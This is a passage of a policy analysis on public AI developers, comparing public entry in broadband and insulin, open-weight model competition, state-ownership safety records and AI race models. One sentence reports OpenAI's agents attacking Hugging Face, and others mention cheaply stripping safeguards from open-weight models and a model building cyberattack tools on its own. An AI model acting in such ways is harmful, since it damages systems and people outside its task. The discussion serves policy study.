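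Research on private companies' speeds is less encouraging. Landgraf (2020) compared cities where public entry was more likely with cities where it was less likely. A city that already owns its electricity utility can build a network more easily, and some states restrict public entry by law. CGO's *Reinvigorating communities will take more than broadband* quotes his finding that municipal services were "associated with lower maximum upload and download speeds" from private cable and telephone-line providers. If those companies had wanted to deter a public rival, they should have offered higher speeds where the threat was serious.

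One explanation is that a company that expects to lose customers to a public network has less to gain from upgrading its own. Wilson (2025) modelled how public and private firms decide where to enter and build, and estimated that municipal networks prevented more private fibre investment than they prompted. But on the same estimates, a ban on public entry would cause a net loss of about $4 billion over ten years, because consumers and municipal networks would lose a combined $27 billion while private companies would gain $23 billion.

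Zou (2025), in *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets*, found a less favourable result for the Boston area. In data from 2015 to 2019, when the main entrants were private, the arrival of a new provider was associated with average plan prices only $1.29 lower but average download speeds 77.6 megabits per second higher. In Zou's simulation of a city-owned fibre network, access to fibre rose by 10%, but the main cable company cut its investment in upgrades by 10% and its speeds by 11%. Customers as a whole were worse off, and poorer households lost the most. By contrast, requiring existing companies to lease their lines to competitors increased consumer surplus by 12% in the simulation.

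Wilson and Zou agree that public entry can discourage private investment but disagree about whether the public benefits overall. Both use simulations, but Wilson's paper is peer-reviewed and Zou's is a working paper covering one metropolitan area, so Wilson's result deserves more weight. ITIF (2021), a technology think tank that would rather make entry easier for private firms, accepts that public competition sometimes leads companies to cut prices or raise speeds slightly, but argues that this reduces long-term investment.

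How a company responds to a rival also depends on the rival's quality. The Fiber Broadband Association, which represents the fibre industry, describes research in Californian cities where cable companies rarely changed their prices in response to slower competitors, even when they lost customers. They did change them when a second provider offered gigabit speeds. Most of these rivals were private, but the same logic would apply to a public one. An AI company might ignore a public model until it could do the work that the company's customers pay for.

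### California's state-branded insulin

California set out more deliberately to change private prices. In early 2023 it signed a ten-year deal for state-branded insulin, and NewsNation's *California to begin selling affordable state-branded insulin beginning next year* reports that officials hoped the state's entry would make prices collapse. The state gave a $50 million contract to Civica, a non-profit drugmaker, rather than making the drug itself. Civica obtained long-acting insulin pens made by Biocon Biologics. CalRx (2025), the state's drug programme, priced a pack of five pens at $45 for pharmacies and suggested that customers pay no more than $55. Sales began in January 2026.

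Prices had fallen sharply long before that. Between 1 and 16 March 2023, the three main manufacturers, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, announced list-price cuts of 70% or more on some insulins. Sanofi cut the price of Lantus, the brand that the Californian pens can replace, by 78%. American Community Media's *California to Offer $11 Insulin* gives the later pharmacy price of Lantus as $92.39 a pack, which implies about $420 before the cut. California announced its contract on 18 March, two days after Sanofi's announcement. The state had been planning its own insulin for some time, so the companies may have taken that into account, but a change in federal rules gave them a stronger reason to cut prices.

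Drug companies pay rebates to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. For a brand-name drug, the basic rebate is at least 23.1% of the average price, and the company owes more if the price has risen faster than inflation. The total could not exceed the price of the drug until 1 January 2024, when a 2021 law removed that limit.

Suppose a pack sells for $420 but would sell for $50 if its price had only kept up with inflation. The company owes a rebate of $370 for the excess increase plus a basic rebate of about $97, a total of $467. The old limit would have capped the total at $420, leaving the company with nothing. Without the limit, it loses $47 on every pack that Medicaid patients use. If it cuts the price to $92, it owes about $63 and keeps $29. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi both timed their cuts to take effect on 1 January 2024, the day the limit ended. The rebate rule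 therefore explains the cuts better than a Californian product that was not yet on sale, although political pressure probably contributed.

The pens have had little visible effect. KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* reported that seven months after they went on sale, California had distributed more than 120,000 packs but did not know how many had reached patients. At an assumed dose of 30 units a day, that would supply about 28,000 people for seven months. Nearly 3.7 million California adults have a diabetes diagnosis, though many of them do not use insulin. According to the state's figures, most popular brands still cost $89 to $411 a pack, so their makers had not matched the state's price. A health policy researcher at the University of Southern California called the effort "largely symbolic" at this stage.

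Much of the problem is getting the pens to patients. Only four insurers had agreed to cover them. A pharmacist in Sacramento had not heard of them, even though Lantus was on back order for about two weeks. Insured patients often pay less than the list price, so they have little reason to ask for an alternative. The pens can still help people without insurance or in an emergency, whether or not any manufacturer responds.

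A government could copy this arrangement in AI by putting its own label on an existing open-weight model and paying a company to run it. It would give up some control in return for lower costs, as AI Singapore does when it adapts other developers' models.

### How open-weight models already put pressure on prices

AI customers have cheap alternatives even without a public developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition between hosts pushes the model's price towards the cost of computing. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

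In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. They found that low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier were driving adoption. According to their report, as cited by Uren (2026), 60% of American token requests in August on OpenRouter, which directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren also cites the report's figure that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

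Neither figure describes the whole market. OpenRouter's data leaves out businesses that buy directly from OpenAI and those that run open-weight models on their own machines. The ratio of 30 is an upper limit, and it covers models that customers pay to use online. Uren notes that the committees did not assess the cost of self-hosting. That cost depends heavily on how busy the machines are. If a rented server costs $20 an hour and can process 20 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1 at full use and $10 at 10% use.

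Open-weight models also put pressure on the terms that proprietary developers offer. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility", and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to the Manhattan Institute, the safeguards on frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack, so it finished the work with a Chinese model on its own servers.

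American companies seem to have responded. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025 and two months later released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Falling computing costs and competition from Google could explain the price cut, but the change in release policy is harder to attribute to lower costs. The change came after Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about open weights.

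The low prices partly reflect public money. The two House committees found that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some Chinese scholars expect influence over norms in return. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* quotes law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using these models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Supporters of a Western public developer hope to spread different norms in a similar way.

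Nobody guarantees that Chinese models will remain freely available. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models, although press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. A public developer could legally commit to keep releasing new models, which might attract businesses even if its models were no better than the free Chinese ones.

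### The proposed national open-weight initiative

The two House committees also want an American alternative, but not a public developer. Their proposed national initiative, as Uren quotes it, would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, "lawful access to American frontier models for training" and guaranteed federal purchases. Access to frontier models would let developers train on those models' answers, a method known as distillation. Uren expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to object strongly, because the companies would be helping to train cheaper competitors.

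Under this plan, private companies would still train and own the models and decide which to release. Any conditions on the government's help would bind only the companies that accepted it, and nobody would have to keep offering models once the subsidies ended. The initiative could therefore increase price competition without giving the state an organisation where it could try out its own testing and release policy.

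The Manhattan Institute proposes a different bargain, in which AI companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for protection from antitrust law. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats. The arrangement would cost the government less than subsidies and would apply to some of the companies whose terms supporters of public AI want to change.

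Other recommendations from the House committees could reduce price pressure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that these recommendations would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and that Cursor already plans to explore phasing out such models. If customers gave up Chinese models before comparable American ones existed, private companies would face less competition for a time. The plan's political prospects are also unclear, because the Republican chairmen who issued the report will lose their positions when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

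### The restrictions of June 2026

Governments can narrow access as well as widen it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, which The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes as setting up a voluntary system for evaluating high-risk frontier models before release. The government later imposed compulsory restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, including Fable 5.

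The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut down all access because it could not reliably comply. An online service can usually determine a user's location but not their citizenship. OpenAI gave way before releasing its next model, GPT-5.6. It agreed to give the government a preview, according to Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), and limited the first release to the United States.

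The government later reversed the order on Anthropic. IAPP's *A view from DC* cites a Politico report that the episode "unnerved" executives, who warned that it could undermine an American programme to sell AI abroad. A foreign business that had built its work around Fable 5 learned that its access depended on decisions in Washington.

A public developer controlled by the same government would offer no better protection, since officials could restrict its service without using export controls. Legislators could strengthen the guarantee by requiring notice and published reasons before any withdrawal, with exceptions for emergencies. Open weights offer firmer protection, because no official or developer can remotely switch off a model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

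### The conflict between wide access and recall

The same permanence is dangerous if a model turns out to be harmful. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This would also apply to a public developer. According to the House committees, removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

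The committees also cite an American frontier developer's finding in September that this model, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

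Careful training can make an open-weight model harder to misuse in its original form. In tests that the Manhattan Institute cites, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models would help businesses that use them as released, but would do much less to stop attackers willing to retrain them.

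The table shows how different arrangements distribute control and cost.

| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Can anyone withdraw access later? | Who pays to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private online service | The company | Yes, the company or sometimes the government | Customers or the company |
| Public online service | The public developer or its government | Yes | Taxpayers, customers or both |
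| Public open-weight release | The public developer or its government | Not for copies already downloaded | Whoever runs it |
| National open-weight initiative | Private developers, subject to any conditions on aid | Not for copies already downloaded | Whoever runs it |

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers little that is new if an equally capable open-weight model already exists. A public developer could therefore wait to publish weights until someone else has released a model of similar ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, according to Hedlin. A public developer that stayed this far behind the best closed models could compete with the free models and offer better documentation, while leaving the newest capabilities to companies that can still withdraw them. The Manhattan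 Institute similarly thinks there is a narrow range in which American open models could be both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

But the most capable model already available may be too dangerous, as the Zhipu case suggests. If every cautious developer waited for a less cautious one and then matched it, the least cautious would set the standard for all. A public developer would need its own limit on dangerous capabilities, even if that meant offering a weaker model than its rivals.

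A public developer could also run each new model as an online service for several months before publishing the weights. Outside testers and users would have time to find faults while the developer could still withdraw the model. The taxpayer would have to help pay for computing during that period, and the state could interrupt the service. Private companies would probably have newer models by the time the weights came out, so the release would mainly put pressure on the prices of their older and cheaper ones.

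## Whether state ownership makes an organisation safer

A public developer can set a safety norm only if it is safe itself. Economic theory gives reasons to expect public ownership to improve safety in some cases and reduce it in others, and the evidence from other industries is just as mixed. Supporters of nationalisation often assume that it would make AI safer, and some opponents, such as Khanna, accept that nationalising the leading laboratories might do so.

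### Cuts that a contract does not forbid

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. Their main example is prisons, where a contract can fix the number of guards but can't fully describe how they should handle a fight.

In their model, the person running the service can work on ideas that cut costs or ideas that improve quality. A private contractor can make any cut that the contract does not forbid and keep the whole saving. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that it gets half of the improvement's value. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of idea. The government could also carry out much of the idea without the manager, which weakens the manager's claim to a reward. Their gains are

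private contractor: c + β/2 − effort

public manager: (λ/2) × (c − b + β) − effort

Here c is the money a cut saves, b is the harm it does to quality, and β is the value of an improvement. λ is the share, between 0 and 1, of an idea's value that the government would lose without the manager.

Suppose a prison could save $1 million by shortening guards' training, but the extra violence would do $0.9 million of harm. It could also adopt a new way of preventing fights that is worth $1 million. Each idea takes $0.3 million of effort to work out, and λ is one half.

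| Idea | Net gain to society | Net gain to private contractor | Net gain to public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training | −$0.2 million | +$0.7 million | −$0.275 million |
| Better prevention of fights | +$0.7 million | +$0.2 million | −$0.05 million |

The contractor carries out both ideas, including the harmful one. The public manager carries out neither, so the publicly run prison avoids the harm but misses the improvement.

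AI developers choose both how far to cut costs and how much to invest in improving quality. A contract can require a company to run a particular test, but it can't easily specify how hard the staff should look for dangers nobody has thought of, so a private company can save money on that search without anyone noticing. New safeguards, however, are quality improvements, and a public manager in Hart and colleagues' model has little reason to invent them. They consider the case for public provision strongest where hidden cuts do great damage and innovation matters little. In frontier AI, hidden cuts can do great damage, but innovation is also important.

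The damage the model predicts does not always appear. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh reviewed studies comparing the cost and quality of public and private prisons and found reason to be "cautiously pleased" with the private ones.

Public managers may also expect the state to cover their losses, which the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. This could either improve or weaken safety. A developer that can't go bankrupt has less need to rush out a model to survive, but also less reason to fear that an accident would ruin it. The state can continue compensating victims after a private company would have run out of money. But the ministers and managers who took the risk would not be paying, and voters may prefer a cheap service now to protection from a disaster that might never happen.

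### Violations of environmental law

A regulator fines a company to make breaking a rule cost more than obeying it. If it fines a city's water department, the city's residents pay, and they are the people the rule protects. The regulator can't realistically close the department either. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, give the example of the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put out of business for polluting.

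Obeying the rule may also be harder for a public body. A private utility can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to approve higher charges. Public bodies also have political allies who can get them exemptions. When courts ruled that the Endangered Species Act barred the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, from finishing its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had concluded in a 1977 essay that people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day management in private hands.

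Konisky and Teodoro tested these ideas on organisations that do the same work under the same law. They used EPA records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for size, past violations, local incomes and several other factors. The table's percentages for violations are relative to the average rate.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
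|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation during the year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Punitive action after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
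| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public bodies break the rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators go easy on them. The differences are also small in absolute terms. A public water utility would commit about one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra testing or reporting violation every five or six years.

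The gap in testing and reporting is more relevant to AI. A water utility may break a health limit because its river is dirty, but late tests and missing reports are mostly the management's fault. A public AI developer that was careless about testing or reporting would set a poor example of transparency.

The study is a limited guide to AI. When Konisky and Teodoro included all types of large air polluters, the public ones still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some public bodies also have harder jobs because they serve people whom private companies would turn away. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the results come mostly from local government.

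In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatisation, one possible response to the findings, can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also improve compliance.

### Nuclear plants after their sale

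Around 2000, about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that were not sold. If, for example, fires fell by three in the first group and by two in the second over the same years, Hausman's method would attribute a reduction of one to the sales.

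Safety seems to have improved. The reactors under new ownership had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the sudden power changes that signal a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they at least give no sign that safety got worse.

Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down. The old owners could recover more of their costs through regulated prices, so they lost less from a shutdown.

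The study is weak evidence about state ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too. It mainly shows what happened when owners became more exposed to the market, and it can't measure the risk of a meltdown directly. Hausman thinks the result depends on a strong safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant, and warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs.

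AI companies do not face the same pressure. A faulty reactor stops producing electricity, but a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack can keep earning money from other customers. The developer loses sales only if customers leave or someone takes the model offline. The US government forced the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but it improvised that decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has inspectors at every plant and standing rules for closing one.

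Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied how reliably reactors ran in almost every country that has them. Reliability is different from safety, but both depend on good maintenance. Opening electricity markets to competition was associated with large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada, and with little or no improvement elsewhere. France's state-controlled reactors were once more reliable than American ones, which an earlier study attributed to standard designs and a single operator that could share lessons between sites. From 2009 to 2018, however, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%. This reversal happened although the two countries did not swap ownership systems, so something other than ownership must explain much of the difference.

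Benson also cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Breakdowns and other forced stoppages fell by 25%. A separate company has its own accounts, so its owner can see more easily whether managers are doing their job. A government could give a public AI developer the same structure.

### Nursing homes

Nursing home customers, like AI customers, struggle to judge the quality of what they are buying. Many residents have dementia, and their families see only part of their care. If private owners cut quality where nobody can check it, nursing homes are a likely place to find the effects.

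*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, all the statistically significant differences favoured not-for-profit homes, and in only three did they all favour for-profit homes. In the pooled results, not-for-profit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Not-for-profit homes also used physical restraints less and did better in official inspections, but those differences could have been due to chance.

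This review compares for-profit nursing homes with not-for-profit ones, which include charities. It therefore does not test public ownership, although people sometimes cite it as evidence in favour. According to Canadian Doctors for Medicare's *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, the Canadian not-for-profit category mixes government homes with charitable and other private ones.

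Studies that treat government nursing homes separately give less consistent results. PNHP's *University of California/Harvard Study Finds Investor-owned Homes Skimp on Nursing*, a press release from doctors who campaign for public health insurance, describes the 1998 inspections of 13,693 American homes. Inspectors cited investor-owned homes for poor care 46.5% more often than non-profit homes and 43% more often than public ones. Public and non-profit homes therefore had almost equal citation rates, which suggests that the profit motive mattered more than state ownership.

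Private nursing homes in Sweden had fewer staff than public ones but scored higher on how they organised and delivered care, according to *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* For-profit and non-profit private homes did not differ significantly.

Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, followed 205,079 Australians during their first year in a long-term care home. They matched residents of similar age and health before comparing government, non-profit and for-profit homes. The differences were clearest in regional areas outside the big cities but not remote from them. Residents of government homes there were 32% less likely than those in non-profit homes to have an unplanned hospital stay, but 20% more likely to die. The researchers found no significant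 difference in deaths between government and for-profit homes.

Fewer hospital stays may mean that government homes prevent more emergencies. They may also mean that staff send sick residents to hospital less often, and the higher death rate makes that hard to rule out. Similarly, if a public AI developer reported fewer incidents than a private company, outsiders would need to know whether it had fewer problems or looked for them less carefully.

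### The Kingston ash spill

On 22 December 2008, a dike failed at the TVA's coal plant in Kingston, Tennessee, releasing more than five million cubic yards of wet coal ash. The ash spread over about 300 acres of land and water and damaged dozens of homes. Nobody died in the spill itself. The clean-up took years and cost more than $1 billion. Many of the clean-up workers later sued the contractor that managed it, saying the ash had made them ill.

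The TVA's inspector general, who investigates the company from within, reported in 2009 that the TVA might have prevented the spill. Concerns about the stability of its ash ponds had appeared in internal documents since the 1980s, but the company had never brought the ponds into its dam-safety programme. The inspector general also criticised the TVA for limiting its inquiry to the technical causes, partly out of fear of lawsuits. A profit-seeking company could have made all of these mistakes for the same reasons.

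Tennessee fined the TVA $11.5 million for the Kingston ash spill, about 1% of the clean-up cost. The TVA's electricity customers paid for both the fine and the clean-up, as the theory of regulating public bodies would suggest. In 2014 a private utility, Duke Energy, spilled far less ash into the Dan River in North Carolina. Its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $102 million. The two penalties are not strictly comparable, because Duke's plea also covered offences at other plants and came after Kingston had made regulators more alert.

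Many private utilities also stored wet ash behind earth dikes, and the federal government had no specific national standards for these ponds until 2015. Kingston is therefore evidence that a company can ignore a known danger even after 75 years of federal ownership, but not that public companies are less safe than private ones.

### NASA's deadline

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come loose during the launch and made a hole in the left wing. The official inquiry, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam.

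NASA faced schedule and budget pressure even though it had no shareholders. The International Space Station was over budget, and the White House and Congress doubted that NASA could manage it. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date. The agency's budget had also lost about 13% of its purchasing power over the previous decade.

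Foam had hit another shuttle during a launch in October 2002. Managers let the flights continue and postponed the deadline for studying the problem until after Columbia's mission. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not arrange for them to be taken. The inquiry concluded that pressure to meet the schedule had influenced managers' decisions. It recommended a technical authority with its own funding that could set and enforce safety requirements independently of the shuttle programme.

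A private contractor did much of the shuttle's routine work, so NASA is not a pure example of public management. But the deadline came from politicians and the agency's own leaders, and a public AI laboratory could easily face a similar deadline. If a president had promised a national model by a certain date, the laboratory's managers would have a strong reason to put off studying a worrying test result until after the launch.

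### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear technology from the army in 1947. At first the government owned all the reactors. A 1954 law let private companies build them and made the commission responsible for encouraging these companies and for protecting the public from accidents.

In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission updated an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident could do. The new estimates were worse, and the commission did not publish them until 1973. Around the same time, scientists from its own laboratories testified that its standards for emergency cooling systems rested on too little research. The commission also had a duty to promote nuclear power, which gave it more reason to keep such doubts private.

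Rothwell (1992), in *Can Nuclear Power Compete*, describes how Congress split the development and safety regulation of nuclear power between two agencies in 1974. The development agency later became part of the Department of Energy, and the safety regulator was the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A fast-changing industry and a series of accidents, starting with a March 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a TVA plant, overwhelmed the commission's staff. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned plant, found that the regulators still had some of the old enthusiasm for promoting the industry.

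The 1974 law also left the government's own nuclear weapons sites largely outside the new commission's control, so the agency that ran them continued to judge their nuclear safety. Decades of production had contaminated several of the sites, and the Department of Energy still expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on cleanup. Congress made clear only in 1992 that states could fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law. This history is a problem for proposals to model a frontier AI developer on the national labs, because some of those labs belong to the same weapons complex.

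Private companies own most nuclear power stations in the United States, and the state controls them mainly through licences and inspections. American civilian nuclear power is therefore better evidence for a strong regulator than for state ownership. This complicates a common argument for nationalising AI. Khanna, for example, reports the view of Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett that AI may deserve the same state control as nuclear technology.

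### Owner, customer and regulator

A state that owns an AI developer will probably also buy its models and regulate its industry. Suppose testers find, a week before release, that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and they want three more months to build safeguards. The regulator should support the delay. The finance ministry, as owner, would lose three months of sales. The defence ministry, as a customer, might want the model immediately because of that same skill. If all three answer to the same prime minister or president, that person decides whose interest takes priority, probably in private.

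A state with only a passive equity stake can face some of the same pressure. If a strict new testing rule reduced the value of Senator Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's annual payment of just over $1,000 would fall by about $100. The government would therefore have a reason to avoid the rule, even without any votes on a company's board.

Sanders and Schneier give the example of Nvidia, whose shares a public fund might hold. If the fund gained as much as private investors when the company's value doubled, its managers would support chip sales just as eagerly. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to public shareholding because they expect to get back more in favourable policies than they give up. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) similarly describes a small public stake as political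 insurance, because giving up 5% of a company may be cheaper than facing an antitrust case or strict regulation.

In the Norwegian case that Sanders and Schneier cite, the sovereign wealth fund has not pushed oil companies towards greener policies, and dependence on those companies has held back the state's own climate policy. The case supports their general worry better than their objection to shares, because the fund invests only abroad. Norway depends on oil mainly because it taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns parts of many oil fields directly and holds two-thirds of Equinor. Sanders and Schneier prefer taxes to shares, but a state that relied on a large AI tax could also become reluctant to restrict the industry. Norway has sometimes acted against its interest as an owner, for example by taxing carbon dioxide from offshore oil and gas production since 1991.

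### Proposals to separate the roles

Kalash would allow public stakes but separate them from the rest of government. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares, rather than any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. Companies in which the state owned shares would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules, and would have to compete for government contracts in open tenders. The state would not promise to rescue them.

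These rules would make it harder for a minister to quietly favour a company. They would not remove the financial interest, because voters would still notice if their dividends fell. They would also prevent the state from using its shares to make a company safer, which is one of Senator Sanders's main reasons for wanting the state to own shares.

Separation is harder for a public developer, because the state can't be a passive owner of an organisation it created to set an example. The state could still give the developer and the regulator different ministers, budgets and legal duties. Norway partly did this in its oil industry. In 2001 it moved the management of the state's direct shares in oil fields from Statoil to a separate company, and in 2004 it split safety regulation from the directorate that manages the country's oil and gas resources.

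A regulator also needs protection from the government that appoints its leaders. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. Even so, President Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much less protection, as the dismissal of its new director within days showed. It would be in a weak position to tell a president that the government's own model was too dangerous to release.

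### When public organisations have been safer

The US Navy has one of the best records of any public organisation that runs dangerous technology. After its nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documents proving that every part keeping the sea out of a submarine meets a fixed standard. The officers responsible for building a submarine on time can't waive these requirements on their own.

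Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines in non-combat accidents, about one every three years. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better engineering must explain part of the improvement, but the Columbia inquiry still recommended that NASA adopt the Navy's approach.

NASA and the Navy were both public, so ownership can't explain the difference in their safety. The Navy gave people outside the project the power to stop it. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and had little power to overrule its managers. A public AI developer would need safety staff whose budget its project managers could not cut, and an outside regulator that could block a release.

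It would also need a budget that matched its schedule. The Columbia inquiry told NASA to fly only as often as its resources allowed. For an AI laboratory, this would mean receiving money for safeguards at the same time as money for training. Politicians would also have to wait until the tests were finished before announcing a release date. Funding for several years at a time would help, although few legislatures like to give up annual control over spending.

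Penalties would have to reach the people who made the decisions. Fining a public laboratory would mostly move money from one part of the government to another. The regulator could instead publish its findings, suspend the laboratory's permission to train larger models, or require the government to replace the responsible managers.

The nursing-home studies also indicate that the absence of a profit motive helps most where owners could otherwise save money by cutting quality that customers can't see. Frontier AI developers could save money this way on safety testing. Even a wholly state-owned developer would lose much of this advantage if it depended on sales. But Renault's dependence on sales also made its example hard for private companies to dismiss.

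## How a public developer could worsen private practice

Even a careful public developer could make private companies less careful. It might speed up their race to build more powerful models or hire away their safety staff. A government could also keep its developer's work secret or use it for political ends, leaving private companies with little worth copying. These risks depend largely on what the state tells its developer to do and how it funds the work.

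### Why racing teams give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of an AI race that later researchers have often built on. Each team starts with a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

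A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε whenever the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time when there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

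s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more hostility both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 1, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for three levels of knowledge.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
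|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

A third team raises the risk in every row, at both levels of hostility, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They found one exception, where extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

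The teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, which weakens the case for disclosure. But the model assumes that even the slightest lead decides the race, so two teams that discover they are level have a strong reason to drop their precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning, and found that disclosure can also reduce competition when teams discover they are far apart. In their model, publicly known capabilities are less risky than privately known ones.

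### Adding a public team or converting a private one

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives very different results depending on whether a state adds a new team to the race or takes over an existing one. The next table again assumes that μ and e are 1 and that nobody knows any team's capability. The first two rows follow from the formula above, and the last two extend the model to a public team that always takes full precautions.

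| Teams in the race | Safety of each private team | Public team's chance of finishing first | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private | 0.50 | none | 50% |
| Two private, one public that must win | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |
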